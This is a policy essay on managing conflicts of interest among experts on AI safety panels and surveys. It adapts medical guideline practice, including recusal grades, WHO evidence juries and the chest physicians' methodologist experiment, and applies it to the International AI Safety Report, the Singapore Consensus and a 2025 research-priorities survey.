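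Guideline chairs don't always disclose their financial ties. *Financial Disclosures Reported by Industry Among Authors* examined American eye-care guidelines and found that six of 30 chairs and co-chairs disclosed ties, while the public register listed payments to 21. The smallest sum was about $62, but the median was about $15,000. The chairs weren't necessarily biased, since companies and medical societies both look for eminent specialists.

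### Committee stacking

Lenzer and colleagues worry most about committee stacking, which means selecting members who are known to support a desired outcome. For example, a chair with shares in an AI developer might invite 14 academics who own no shares but have all argued that fears about AI are exaggerated. Only one of the 15 members would have a financial conflict, so the panel would easily meet a limit on conflicted members, even though its conclusion would be almost certain from the start.

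Their remedy is for members to state their beliefs about the treatment when nominated and again when the panel finishes. The convener can check the first statement against what each person has published. In AI safety, the convener could ask each candidate for a probability, such as the chance of a catastrophe within ten years, and publish the range. If all 15 answers fell between 1% and 3% while a wider survey of the field ranged from 1% to 50%, readers would see that the panel didn't reflect the field's range of views. Lenzer and colleagues also want panels to publish a minority report from members who disagree, but a panel chosen so that everyone agrees won't have one to publish.

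Lenzer chose her co-authors and working group for their known concerns about bias in guidelines. That is reasonable for a manifesto, but it makes their agreement weak evidence of what other specialists think. Lenzer and her co-authors also acknowledge that no evidence supports precise rules on a panel's composition.

### Tests for a chair

Financial conflicts are the easiest to test for. The convener should find someone else if the panel's answer could noticeably change the income of a candidate or their family, or if the candidate runs an organisation whose income depends heavily on the answer. *Clinical practice guideline for social anxiety disorder (2021)* describes a Japanese panel that used a graded version of this test, sorting members' financial ties into three categories. Members in the middle category could vote but could not be chair or vice-chair, while those in the top category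 could not vote either. A convener in AI safety could similarly set bands for the value of members' shares and choose a chair who owns none.

Opinions and research interests need a less strict test, because almost every senior person in AI safety has them. The convener can ask whether the candidate has publicly argued for one of the answers under consideration, and then which decisions the chair would make alone. A chair with a known position does less harm if someone else picks the members and settles disputes over wording. Panels of the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute divided the job similarly. Under the institute's *Guideline Executive Committee Policy for Managing Potential Conflicts of Interest*, a co-chair with no ties to the matter being decided oversaw the vote.

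### The chair of the *International AI Safety Report*

The 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) lists its chair, Yoshua Bengio, as affiliated with the Université de Montréal, Mila (a Quebec research institute that he founded) and his nonprofit, LawZero. Under the 2024 procedures, the chair had the final say. According to the 2026 edition, however, the writers "jointly had full discretion" over the content under Bengio's leadership, and he had "ultimate responsibility" for it. It is unclear who would prevail if Bengio and the writers disagreed.

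Bengio has an institutional interest through LawZero, whose case for funding becomes stronger the more seriously governments take the risks of advanced AI. He also has well-known opinions on those risks. The Institute of Medicine's rule for chairs covers institutional and intellectual conflicts, so it would probably exclude him. WHO's rule strictly bars only financial conflicts, so its effect would depend on whether he has a financial stake in LawZero, such as a salary.

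There is a good case for keeping him anyway. The report summarises research and makes no policy recommendations, so a conflict of interest can do less damage than it could in a vote on a drug. Representatives of more than 30 countries and international organisations review the drafts. None of the named writers is listed as working for a frontier developer. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI appear only as reviewers, and WHO also accepts people with conflicts in that role. The team does not look one-sided either, since Sayash Kapoor was one of the writers and Arvind Narayanan was a senior adviser, and both are prominent sceptics of predictions of AI catastrophe. There may also be no equally eminent candidate for chair who has no published views.

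But reviewers can object only to what is in a draft, and they can't tell which writers the chair decided not to invite. Under the 2024 procedures, the governments' representatives had the right to record a dissent, but the writers did not. The procedures also gave the secretariat the job of advising the chair on whom to appoint. Its staff are therefore among the people best placed to question Bengio's choices, but five of the 14 people in the 2026 secretariat work at Mila, the institute he founded.

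Bengio has a moderate conflict of interest, but replacing him would probably do the report more harm than good. A less disruptive solution is to give some of his powers to other people. A co-chair with different views could approve the list of writers and make the final decisions on passages about the kind of research LawZero does.

### Members: a minority or half

The Institute of Medicine allows only a minority of members to have conflicts of interest, while the two American cardiology societies allow half but bar those members from the relevant votes. In their current procedures (ACC/AHA, 2025), the societies argue that experts with conflicts can improve a guideline if the societies disclose and manage those conflicts properly.

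The societies are much stricter about guidelines on preventing disease. Under ACC/AHA (2019), everyone on a prevention committee had to be free of relevant ties from a year before appointment until a year after publication. The societies evidently thought they could find enough experts who met this rule. A panel on national AI policy is more like a prevention committee than a panel on heart surgery, because its advice affects large numbers of people who never asked for it.

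A rule that lets half the committee have conflicts can also exclude drug company employees. The American College of Cardiology bars even part-time industry employees from the committees that write its other clinical documents. An AI panel with seven professors who hold grants from developers is different from one with seven developer employees, even though a simple count of members with conflicts would be the same for both.

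On a panel of 15, both limits allow seven conflicted members. On a panel of 16, the cardiologists would allow eight and the Institute of Medicine seven, but the rule about voting makes much more difference than the extra member.

Suppose a convener picks 15 people at random from a large pool of experts, and a share p of the pool has conflicts. The chance of meeting the limit is

P(at most 7) = Σ C(15, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹⁵⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 0 to k = 7,

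where C(15, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of 15. The last column of the table shows the chance of meeting a stricter limit of three.

| Share of the pool with conflicts | At most 7 of 15 | At most 3 of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 99.9% | 82% |
| 40% | 79% | 9% |
| 50% | 50% | 2% |
| 60% | 21% | 0.2% |

The top row roughly describes the field if only a current job at a developer counts as a conflict and the lower estimate of how many technical safety researchers work at developers is right. If the convener also counts grants, shares and recent jobs, the field could easily be in one of the lower rows. The definition of a conflict therefore affects the result more than the choice between "a minority" and "half".

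Conveners can collect declarations before choosing the panel. *2021 ACC/AHA/SVM/ACP Advanced Training Statement on Vascular Medicine* used this approach to make sure that the chair and most members had no relevant ties. A convener could also draw eight names at random from the experts without conflicts and seven from the rest. This guarantees that members with conflicts are a minority, and it makes the panel harder to stack because nobody picks the individuals. Even if 60% of experts have conflicts, a pool of 20 would contain the eight unconflicted people the panel needs, though all eight would have to accept. A shortage of unconflicted experts becomes serious only on narrow subjects that very few people understand.

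On a panel of 15, a limit of seven conflicted members stops them from outvoting everyone else, but it doesn't stop them from blocking a recommendation. Under the 80% agreement that the 2026 sepsis panel required, four members could block one. This is a particular problem in AI because a developer will often want a panel to recommend nothing. If conflicted members can vote under an 80% rule, the limit should be three. The 2009 National Academies report suggested a similar limit of 25% to 30% of a panel, or three or four people out of 15. New ties can also push a panel over its limit partway through its work, which is why staff at the cardiology societies check for them every 90 days.

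### Who wrote the Singapore Consensus

For example, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) lists 14 steering committee members and 94 other contributors, not counting the writing coordinators and secretariat. The table sorts them by published affiliation, using the first for anyone with two.

| Affiliation | Steering committee | Other contributors |
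|---|---|---|
| University | 6 | 16 |
| Research institute | 4 | 7 |
| Nonprofit organisation | 2 | 32 |
| Government or international body | 1 | 14 |
| Company that builds large AI models | 0 | 11 |
| Other company | 0 | 11 |
| Industry association | 1 | 0 |
| Other or unclear | 0 | 3 |

The 11 contributors from model-building companies include two from Anthropic and one each from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance, Huawei and G42. They make up 12% of the contributors, well within all the medical limits.

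Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum sits on the steering committee, though no developer has its own seat. Leading developers set up the Forum and fund it, so his seat may represent the shared interests of several companies. WHO treats trade associations like companies when it decides whose money to refuse, and a convener could reasonably do the same when choosing members. The Forum knows how developers work in practice, but it could have provided that knowledge as an adviser or reviewer.

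Listed affiliations can leave out relevant interests. The table counts the Shanghai AI Lab as a research institute, but the lab trains its own large language models. Counting its staff as developer staff would put one person from a developer on the steering committee and raise the number among the other contributors from 11 to 15. Jaan Tallinn is listed under the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, with no mention of his investment in Anthropic. Bengio is listed only under Mila, with no mention of his organisation LawZero. One of the research priorities is to use AI systems that don't act as agents to monitor those that do, which is close to LawZero's own research programme. The idea has many other supporters, but a reader of the list wouldn't know that a steering committee member's organisation works on it.

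A count of names also gives everyone equal weight, although people who draft and revise a text have more influence than those who comment on it. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, Concordia AI and the Future of Life Institute each have a steering seat, and together they supply five of the seven writing coordinators and the entire secretariat. Across all these roles, the Future of Life Institute has seven people and Anthropic has two. A check for committee stacking should therefore cover campaign groups as well as companies.

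The Consensus also draws on the *International AI Safety Report* for its proposals, and four of the Consensus's 14 steering members worked on the report's 2026 edition. Bengio chaired it, and Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang were senior advisers. Agreement between the two documents is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two separate groups would be.

The most common interest among the steering members is in research funding, not in AI developers. The Consensus calls for more public and private investment in AI safety research, and 12 of the 14 members work for universities, research institutes or nonprofits, the kinds of organisation that could receive the money. Most of the committee arguably has a conflict over whether to spend more, which would exceed the Institute of Medicine's limit. The researchers are still the right people to say which problems need work, but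 a convener could leave the size of the total budget to people who won't apply for the money, such as finance officials and scientists from other fields.

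## Recusal in panels and its equivalent in surveys

Even on a carefully chosen panel, some members will have a conflict of interest on some questions. Recusal keeps them away from those questions and lets them work on the rest. Several British health bodies use grades of recusal much like WHO's.

### Grades of recusal

The mildest response is to announce the conflict and let the expert take part in everything. The UK National Screening Committee's *Mitigating conflicts of interests in UK NSC work* gives the example of someone whose employer runs an already approved study on the topic.

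The first grade of actual recusal lets the expert speak but not vote. The Screening Committee applies it to a researcher who is taking part in a study of treatments but gets no money or other benefit from it. The expert can still persuade other members, and one who wins over three colleagues has more influence than an ordinary member with one vote. Under its internal guidelines, WHO therefore allows this arrangement only so that members can hear from the best-qualified experts, and instructs staff to monitor it carefully, according to extracts that the advocacy group KEI put online as *WHO Conflict of Interest Guidelines*.

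MHRA's *Code of Practice*, which covers the committees that advise the UK's medicines regulator, has a stricter version. An outside expert with a conflict may present information and answer questions, but leaves before the discussion and the vote. The committee still gets the expert's information, and its members can disagree with the expert without the expert present. This helps because people in the lottery experiments found it harder to reject advice after the adviser had disclosed a conflict.

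The next grade of recusal is to leave the room for the whole item. WHO's *Handbook for Guideline Development* (2014) gives two examples. Dr A.F. missed only the item on a drug made by his spouse's employer, while Dr N.C., who owned shares in one maker of antivirals, missed every item on antivirals. The wider exclusion makes sense because a recommendation for a rival's antiviral could affect the value of her shares. She had also run trials for four other companies, but these didn't restrict her further because none involved products related to the guideline.

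In the strictest grade, the expert doesn't get the papers either. On most MHRA committees, if a member reports a conflict early enough, staff leave the papers for that item out of the member's pack. NICE's policy (2018, last updated in November 2025) gives the example of a committee member who works for a company whose product competes with the one under review. The papers might contain the other company's commercial secrets.

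Withholding papers could be even more useful in AI than in medicine. A panel's papers might describe a developer's unreleased model, which would interest its rivals. They might also include the questions in a safety test. A developer that has seen the questions can train a model to answer them, whereas a drug can't be prepared for a trial in this way.

Recusal rules also need to specify how long recusal lasts. Under the MHRA's code, a member who has sold shares in a company can usually rejoin discussions after three months, and one who has received a payment can rejoin after 12. Someone who played a significant part in developing a product is usually barred from ever discussing it. By the same reasoning, an engineer who helped to train a model shouldn't judge its safety, even years after leaving the company.

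### One company's drug and every developer's models

These rules work well for a guideline because its questions concern different products. Dr N.C. could help with every recommendation that did not concern antivirals. When a panel considers one company's drug, the members with ties to that company or its competitors leave, and usually many others remain.

A rule requiring every developer to submit new models for outside testing would affect all the companies at once. The closest equivalent in medicine is a question about a whole class of drugs. For such questions, the MHRA requires members to declare their interests as usual, but whether they can take part depends on the class of products and the kind of advice.

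Suppose a 15-member panel on AI policy consists of:

- two employees of a frontier developer, Alpha
- a former employee of its rival, Beta, who still owns Beta shares
- two professors whose laboratories have grants from Alpha
- three people from nonprofits that test models
- three safety researchers who depend on grants
- a lawyer, a statistician, an economist and a nuclear engineer, none of whom has ties to AI

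WHO would probably have kept Alpha's employees off the panel, but many AI panels include such people. The table sorts five questions by how many members would have to withdraw from each. The rule applied here covers anyone who would be judging their own work, and anyone whose income, employer or laboratory could gain or lose from the answer.

| Question | Who would withdraw | Members left |
|---|---|---|
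| Which of two published tests for deception gives fewer false alarms? | The tester who designed one of them | 14 |
| Is Alpha's new model safe enough to release? | Alpha's employees, the professors and the owner of Beta shares | 10 |
| Should governments require outside testing of every new model? | The same five people and the three testers | 7 |
| Should governments spend more on AI safety research? | The professors, the testers and the safety researchers | 7 |
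| How likely is AI to cause a catastrophe within ten years? | Everyone except the four without ties | 4 |

The rule works for the first two questions, but on mandatory testing it removes more than half the panel. The five people with ties to developers would probably lean against the requirement, while the testers would lean towards it because it would bring them work. The convener can't assume that these biases cancel out, so both groups have to leave. The safety researchers would then go from a fifth of the panel to three of the seven people deciding, and they might gain indirectly if the requirement increased demand for safety work.

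Just as many people would have to recuse themselves from the question about research spending, but they would be the safety researchers rather than Alpha's employees. A convener who checks only for ties to developers would miss the safety researchers' conflict of interest.

Some organisations would exclude fewer people. NICE treats a company grant to someone's employer as an indirect interest, which usually only has to be declared. The two professors could then stay for the decision on mandatory testing, so nine members would take part instead of seven. MHRA would generally exclude them from the discussion and vote only if the grant paid for work on the specific product under consideration.

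NICE also refuses to appoint anyone it expects to exclude from more than half of a committee's discussions. If the five questions were the panel's whole agenda, Alpha's employees and the testers would each miss at least three, so they would fail this test. WHO's guidelines similarly exclude an expert altogether if there would be little point in having them for the remaining discussions. A convener can run this check on a draft agenda before inviting anyone.

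Dividing a question into parts can preserve some of the expertise that recusal would remove. Whether outside testing should be mandatory depends partly on how long testing takes and how often outsiders find problems that developers missed. Alpha's employees know how long their own tests took, and the testers know what they found. Both groups could answer the panel's questions on these points and then leave before it discussed whether to recommend the requirement, as MHRA's outside experts do.

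Dividing the question about catastrophe wouldn't help much. Recusal would leave the estimate to four people who probably know less about AI than anyone else on the panel. This kind of estimate works better as a survey question that everyone answers separately.

### Equivalents for surveys

A survey respondent with a conflict of interest can distort their own answer but can't persuade the other respondents, so the convener can collect the answer and decide later how to use it. This doesn't work for a panel, because discounting a member's view after the discussion doesn't undo its influence on the other members.

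To do this, the convener needs to know which answers came from people with conflicts. The background questions in the 2025 priorities survey by O'Brien and colleagues covered field, position, years of experience and type of organisation, but not funding or shares. Adding questions about funding and shares to the same anonymous questionnaire would have linked respondents' interests to their ratings without collecting names. If a survey has several rounds, the software can give each respondent a random code. Someone outside the research team can keep the list that matches codes to names and destroy it after the last round.

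Some people will skip these questions, as ten of the 53 respondents skipped the background questions in the priorities survey. The convener should report those who skip as a separate group and not assume they have no conflicts, since people with large interests may be the most likely to skip.

The convener can then publish the results for all respondents, for those with conflicts and for those without. Suppose 12 people estimate the chance of some disaster. Four have ties to developers and answer 2%, 3%, 5% and 10%. The other eight answer 5%, 5%, 8%, 10%, 15%, 20%, 30% and 50%. The median is 9% for all 12, 4% for the four with ties and 12.5% for the eight without. Readers who saw only the 9% wouldn't know that the two groups' medians differed by a factor of about three.

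Medians also limit the effect of exaggeration. If the person who said 50% had said 90% to make a point, the average of all 12 answers would have risen from about 14% to 17%, but the median would have stayed at 9%.

As with the votes on drugs, a gap between the groups doesn't prove that money changed anyone's answer, so the result without the conflicted respondents isn't necessarily the right one. But the comparison shows whether the headline result depends on people with a stake in it. The convener should decide which ties count as conflicts before seeing any answers. Otherwise, the convener could easily try several definitions and publish the most convenient result.

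In a survey, the closest equivalent to leaving the room is not rating one's own research area. Before respondents rate each area, the convener can ask whether they have published on it, are paid to work on it or have applied for funding to do so. If a respondent answers yes, the software can skip the ratings for that area or mark them. Marking is better because the convener can then calculate the ranking with and without the marked ratings.

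### Recalculating the 2025 ranking

The priorities survey shows how much a single recusal can matter. "Evaluating deception, scheming, situational awareness, and persuasion" ranked third out of 76 areas, but only four people rated it, so one recusal would have removed a quarter of its ratings. The four ratings averaged 4.75 for importance and 4.25 for tractability, giving a score of 20.19.

Suppose one of the four works on deception and recuses themselves. If n people gave an average of m and the person who leaves gave r, the new average is

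(n × m − r) / (n − 1).

If that person gave 5 for importance, the new average is (4 × 4.75 − 5) / 3 = 4.67. The table shows the results for four possible pairs of ratings, assuming the other areas stay the same.

| Ratings removed (importance, tractability) | New importance | New tractability | Product | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 4.67 | 4.00 | 18.67 | Fifth |
| 4 and 5 | 5.00 | 4.00 | 20.00 | Third |
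| 5 and 4 | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 | Joint second |
| 4 and 4 | 5.00 | 4.33 | 21.67 | First |

One person's recusal could therefore move the area to anywhere from first to fifth. It would rise to first if the specialist had given it the lowest of the four ratings, so recusal doesn't always lower the score of the specialist's own field. Recusal removes a rating that might be biased, whether that rating was high or low.

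The effect is smaller where more people gave ratings. Sixteen people rated research on detecting hidden capabilities in models, which came sixth with a score of 18.59. Removing someone who gave it 5 and 5 would lower the score by 0.4, compared with 1.5 for the deception area. Hidden-capabilities research would still fall to eighth, because the areas just below it had almost the same score.

Recusal could also remove areas from the ranking, because the survey required at least three ratings on each scale. Nine of the 76 ranked areas had exactly three on at least one scale. These included the top two, which were research on how abilities emerge as models grow and tests of whether models could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. If one person who had rated both scales withdrew from each of these two areas, both would drop out and the deception area would come first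 with its own ratings unchanged. If every area lost two raters, 34 of the 76 would drop out, including eight of the top 15.

A survey that will use recusal therefore needs more ratings per area. This one collected 546 assessments of 105 areas, or about five each. If half of an area's raters work on it and the convener wants five who don't, the area needs ten raters. At the same response rate, doubling the number of respondents would have taken about 1,000 invitations instead of 515. Asking each respondent to rate ten more areas in neighbouring fields would have taken less work, and the extra ratings would have come from people with less to gain.

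Even a convener who never asked about interests can check how fragile a ranking is. They can remove one respondent at a time, recalculate the ranking, and publish the highest and lowest place each area reaches. Funders could then see when a place in the top five depends on one person, though not whether anyone was biased.

### Protecting respondents in small groups

Breaking down published results by respondents' interests can reveal individual answers. Only one respondent to the priorities survey gave government as their main affiliation. A "government median" would be that person's answer, and colleagues who knew that person had taken part could tell whose it was.

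In very small groups, even an average can reveal the individual ratings behind it. Four whole-number ratings on a five-point scale can average 4.75 only if three people gave 5 and one gave 4. The top-ranked area averaged 5.00 for importance across three people, so all three must have rated it 5.

Reporting average ratings with and without conflicted respondents can also reveal an individual's answer, even when both averages look anonymous, because readers can work out the difference between the totals. If four people average 4.75 and the three without conflicts average 4.67, the ratings add up to 19 and 14, so the person with the conflict gave 5.

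A simple safeguard is to publish no figure for a group of fewer than five people, and no two figures whose groups differ by fewer than five people. This limit is arbitrary, and a survey on a sensitive subject might need a higher one. A limit of five would rule out most comparisons within single areas of the priorities survey, because only 13 of the 76 ranked areas had at least ten ratings on both scales, the minimum for two groups of five.

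The convener can avoid this by combining areas. With 546 assessments, O'Brien and colleagues could have compared all specialists' ratings of their own areas with all outsiders' ratings. A finding that specialists rated their own areas half a point higher, for example, would have identified nobody. It would also have helped readers judge the whole ranking, although specialists might rate an area highly because its importance attracted them to it. Broad categories, such as "any pay, shares or grants from a developer", also reveal less than a list of companies and amounts.

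### What to report

A convener also has to explain these steps to readers. *Reporting Conflicts of Interest and Funding in Healthcare Guidelines* (Xun, Estill and colleagues, 2024) provides a checklist for this, RIGHT-COI&F. Of its 27 items, 18 cover contributors' interests and nine cover funding. Sixteen of the same 27 describe an organisation's general policy, and the other 11 describe what happened on a particular guideline. An organisation with a complete published policy can refer readers to it and report only the 11. A convener with no policy should report all 27, and this probably applies to many one-off AI surveys.

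The checklist covers what to report, not how to manage a conflict, so a panel could satisfy it while letting members with conflicts vote, as long as it reported doing so. Its developers based it on earlier research, a survey of 27 experts and three online meetings, but had not yet tested it on real guidelines. Some of the 44 people involved reported that they had done research on conflicts of interest or served on boards that manage them. The coordinating team decided that none of the reported interests was a conflict and excluded nobody, though some people might have had one under a strict definition of intellectual conflict.

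Item 18, the most relevant to recusal, covers whether the organisers excluded anyone or restricted their role. Guideline organisations often leave this out. In a separate review of guideline manuals, Xun and colleagues found that 28 covered the publication of conflicts, but only six of those required guidelines to report how the organisers had assessed and managed them.

The table adapts the main items to AI panels and surveys.

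| What the checklist asks for | On a panel | In a survey |
|---|---|---|
| The policy used and where to find it | A link to the rules, including the grades of recusal | A link to the questions about interests and the analysis plan |
| Declarations, including "no interest" | A summary for each member | The number of people with each type of interest, with none, and with no answer |
| Checks on accuracy | Who checked the declarations, and how | The same, or a statement that anonymity made checks impossible |
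| Which interests counted as conflicts | The decision for each member | The definition, and when the convener chose it |
| Exclusions and restrictions | Who left, for which question, and at what stage | Results with and without conflicted respondents, and how the convener treated ratings of people's own areas |
| Funders and their role | Names, grant numbers, any conditions, and any part in the work | The same, including any say over the questions |

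Surveys should also report how much their results change when any one respondent is removed. The checklist doesn't include this because guideline panels don't average ratings the way surveys do.

These details can be reported briefly. For the invented panel, an entry in the style of WHO's examples could read: "Dr L.P. works for Alpha. She answered questions about how long outside testing takes, then left before the discussion and vote on whether to require it." A survey report could include: "Of 120 respondents, 30 declared pay, shares or grants from a developer, 78 declared none and 12 did not answer. The median estimate was 9% for all respondents, 4% for those who declared ties and 12% for those who declared none. The organisers defined these groups before the survey opened."

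## What to do when most experts have conflicts

Recusal works only if enough people remain to make the decision. On the hypothetical 15-member panel, it left seven members to decide on mandatory testing and four to estimate the chance of catastrophe. Medical organisations with this problem let conflicted experts explain the evidence but have other people make the decision.

### WHO's evidence jury

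In its 2012 handbook, WHO suggested that staff use an evidence jury when they needed input from conflicted experts. At least two thirds of the group must have no conflicts, and these members become the jury. The conflicted experts present the evidence and their views to everyone in an open session, then leave. The jury then writes and approves the recommendations in a closed session.

Under ordinary recusal, the chair may have to send a colleague out of the room halfway through a meeting, whereas with a jury the experts know from the start that they are witnesses. It is unclear how often WHO has used a jury, or whether juries produce better recommendations than ordinary panels.

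In a group of 15, at least ten people must have no conflicts. If 40% of the pool has conflicts, a randomly drawn group would meet this requirement 40% of the time. That falls to 15% if half the pool has conflicts, and to 3% if 60% does. The convener therefore has to look for people without conflicts. If 60% of the pool has conflicts, finding ten eligible people would mean screening about 25, or about 50 if half of those eligible declined.

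Even then, jurors from within AI safety would share an interest in the field's funding, so it is better to recruit most jurors from outside the field. The table lists people who could serve on a jury deciding, for example, whether governments should require outside testing of every new model.

| Possible juror | Useful skill | Ties to check |
|---|---|---|
| Statistician who works on clinical trials | Judging whether a test result is reliable | Consulting for companies that sell medical AI |
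| Aviation or nuclear safety engineer | Knowing how outside inspection works in a dangerous industry | An employer that hopes to inspect AI models |
| Computer scientist from a distant field, such as databases | Following technical claims about models | Grants and computing credits from developers |
| Economist who studies regulation | Estimating the cost of delay | Fees from technology companies |
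| Retired judge or senior civil servant | Questioning witnesses who disagree | Work for law or lobbying firms with AI clients |

A jury of ten could include two of each. Several jurors should be able to read a technical report on a model without help, or the jury will have to rely on the presenters' account of it.

The presenters could be a developer's safety researcher, someone who tests models for a living, and a professor who thinks mandatory testing is premature. A methodologist without conflicts, rather than any of the presenters, should write the evidence summary, and the jurors should read it before they meet the presenters. If the jurors have a question after the presenters leave, they can send it in writing and share the answer with all the presenters, so that someone with a different view can correct it.

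Jurors need more careful checks than presenters do, because the jury's authority depends on their having no conflicts. Canada's 2017 guideline on opioids for chronic pain had a similar structure, with a voting panel of 15 and a separate committee of clinical experts who had no vote. The organisers had pledged that no voter would have ties to opioid makers. After publication, it emerged that at least one opioid maker had paid one of the 15 for speaking engagements, according to CHAT News Today's *Review of new opioid guidelines finds conflict of interest had no affect*. A review from CIHR, Canada's health research agency, concluded that the guideline rested on sound evidence, but CIHR had helped to pay for the guideline and so had a reason to want that result.

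### Information from companies

Under a separate WHO rule, people who work for companies with an interest in a guideline may contribute only if the company's information or opinions are essential to a valid guideline. In that case, WHO must give every interested company, or the companies' umbrella organisations, an equal opportunity to contribute. Company staff take part only in the steps that need them and see no papers from the rest of the work. They may never attend a meeting that decides on the final recommendations, and the guideline must report their involvement.

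Industry representatives don't fill in a declaration of interests. According to the WHO guidelines that KEI put online, they attend as "an industry spokesperson", so nobody expects independent advice from them. A convener who invites a developer's engineer "in a personal capacity" makes her opinion look independent, although the developer still pays her salary.

Much of the information that an AI panel needs would pass the test of being essential, because only developers have it. For the jury on mandatory testing, a convener could send every frontier developer the same written questions, with the same deadline:

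- How many working days did you spend on safety tests for each of your last three models?
- How often did outside testers find a serious problem that your own staff had missed?
- What did you change as a result?
- Which of your safety test results have you not published, and why?

The convener would publish the answers and name the developers that didn't reply. It would ask every developer, because a panel that heard from only one might turn that company's practices into a rule for its rivals. The Frontier Model Forum could answer for its members, but the convener would need to invite other developers separately.

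Under this rule, the Singapore Consensus's 11 contributors from model-building companies could have supplied information but not helped settle the text.

The weakness is that each developer chooses what to reveal and might describe its tests in a way that hides how many it cut short. The convener can ask for the records behind a few answers and have a statistician without conflicts inspect them under a confidentiality agreement. That won't uncover everything, but a developer that expects an inspection has a reason to answer carefully.

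WHO's rule also treats a company as having a single opinion, but a developer's safety staff may disagree with its official answer. The convener could hear privately from staff who disagree, and also from former employees, who would speak for themselves and fill in the usual disclosure form. The convener would need to check their evidence too, since some will have a grievance and others will be bound by a confidentiality agreement.

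### The chest physicians' experiment

The American College of Chest Physicians tried a third arrangement in the ninth edition of its guideline on drugs that prevent blood clots, published in 2012. A methodologist without conflicts led each of the 14 chapters that made recommendations, and a leading specialist, who could have conflicts, served as deputy. Specialists with conflicts could collect, summarise and interpret the evidence, but they were supposed to stay out of the final discussion and vote on any recommendation their conflict affected. The college also turned down 13 of 150 nominees because their financial conflicts were too great.

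*Giving a prominent role to methodologists with GRADE expertise* (Akl, Karl and Guyatt) describes interviews with 23 chapter leaders (methodologists) and deputies (specialists) in the summer of 2009, before the panels started work. Both groups thought the changes would help with conflicts and with the guideline's public image. But the deputies saw their new title as an unfair demotion and felt that the policy treated experts as "ethically suspect". Some of them feared that methodologists who didn't know the subject would produce a worse guideline, and the methodologists also worried about their own lack of knowledge.

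Neumann's doctoral thesis, *Clinical Practice Guidelines* (2014), reports what the same people thought afterwards. Six of the ten leading specialists had become more positive. The other four were still sceptical, especially about counting research and opinions as conflicts, which one specialist called "just crap". Even the sceptics valued having a methodologist without conflicts. The two leaders worked well together in 12 of the 14 chapters but clashed in the other two, where those involved said they were unwilling to work on the guideline again.

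Some specialists also complained that the policy ignored the methodologists' interests. Methodologists had built careers on GRADE, and some had written systematic reviews that the panels used. The objection is reasonable, and by the policy's own logic those interests should have counted.

The rule on recusal largely failed. Twelve of the 15 people interviewed said panels had followed it loosely, and one methodologist admitted letting everyone keep commenting until all were more or less happy with the wording. The methodologists had to enforce the rule against more senior colleagues. Only one of the nine methodologists was a full professor, compared with seven of the ten specialists.

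Anonymous voting made recusal even harder to enforce. In February 2011, 63 panellists voted by electronic keypad on nine disputes that individual panels hadn't been able to settle. The organisers had told them repeatedly not to vote if they had a conflict. Neumann and his colleagues later asked everyone how they had voted and searched more than 1,400 publications for the panellists' ties. They found relevant conflicts in eight of the disputes. In one of these, all 14 conflicted panellists abstained, perhaps because somebody had called out "You are conflicted" to a speaker during the discussion. In the other seven, conflicted panellists abstained eight of the 102 times they should have. In two disputes, their votes could have changed the result.

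Not all of these people knowingly broke the rule. Their declarations had covered only their own chapters, but the disputes came from several chapters. Some of the ties that the search found may also have been too old to count. A convener can avoid much of this by collecting declarations that cover the whole agenda and giving voting devices only to those who may vote. Neumann and his colleagues were developing software to block votes from people with declared conflicts. The *European Association of Endoscopic Surgery Clinical Practice Guideline Protocol*, written for a planned guideline on gallbladder inflammation, has an auditor, rather than the panel's leader, make sure that conflicted members leave before the final discussion.

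### Why the recommendations became weaker

The share of strong recommendations in the chest physicians' guideline fell from 64% in the eighth edition to 33% in the ninth. Agoritsas, Neumann and colleagues (2017) compared the two editions in *Guideline conflict of interest management and methodology heavily impacts on the strength of recommendations* and attributed the drop to conflict management and methodology together.

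It is hard to say how much of the change came from the conflict policy. The college's leaders also wanted panels to apply GRADE more strictly, which would lower some ratings of certainty and so weaken recommendations regardless of who voted. The evidence and many of the panellists had changed too. Recusal probably contributed little, since so few people obeyed it. Neumann suggests that the methodologists' leadership may have mattered more. That is plausible, but a methodologist brings both independence and a stricter method, and comparing two editions can't separate their effects.

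A drop in strong recommendations is an improvement only if the earlier recommendations were stronger than the evidence justified. Neumann and his colleagues were unsure how to judge whether the policy had produced a better guideline, or who should judge. They expected the methodologists to say that it had and at least some of the specialists to disagree. They also acknowledged their own investment in GRADE. Guyatt, who helped design the conflict policy, supervised the thesis.

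The convener of an AI safety panel could run a better test by giving the same evidence summary to a jury and to the conflicted experts, having both groups vote separately using the same method, and publishing both results. Any difference between the results couldn't then come from the evidence or the method. It could still come from the experts' greater knowledge rather than their conflicts, but readers would know whether the choice of voters affected the answer.

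### Methodologists for an AI report

Putting methodologists in charge would suit a long report with separate chapters on, say, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI systems. Few people in AI safety have the job title, but people from other fields have the skills:

- Researchers who run systematic reviews in medicine or social science could lead chapters that summarise many studies.
- Specialists in educational testing could judge whether a benchmark measures the ability it is supposed to measure.
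- Statisticians from insurance or engineering could lead chapters on rare disasters.

A methodologist can have conflicts too. Someone whose organisation sells tests of AI models shouldn't lead a chapter on whether governments should require such tests, and a forecasting researcher shouldn't lead one on how much to trust forecasts. The deputy could be a professor with a grant from a developer, but the developer's own employees would come under the stricter rule for companies.

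The methodologists should also be senior enough to tell a famous researcher to leave the room, or have an auditor who will do it for them.

A methodologist who applied GRADE would rate most evidence on catastrophic risk from AI as low or very low certainty, so most recommendations would be conditional. That would suit a developer who opposed binding rules, even if nobody with ties to the company had voted. The convener should decide before the work starts when a panel may use GRADE's exception for catastrophic harm to make a strong recommendation despite weak evidence, because a decision made later will look like a way to get a particular answer.

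### Whether outsiders would judge worse

The main objection to these arrangements is that they take decisions away from the people who know most. A frontier developer's staff have seen unpublished test results, training runs that went wrong and models that are months from release, while a jury of engineers and statisticians has not.

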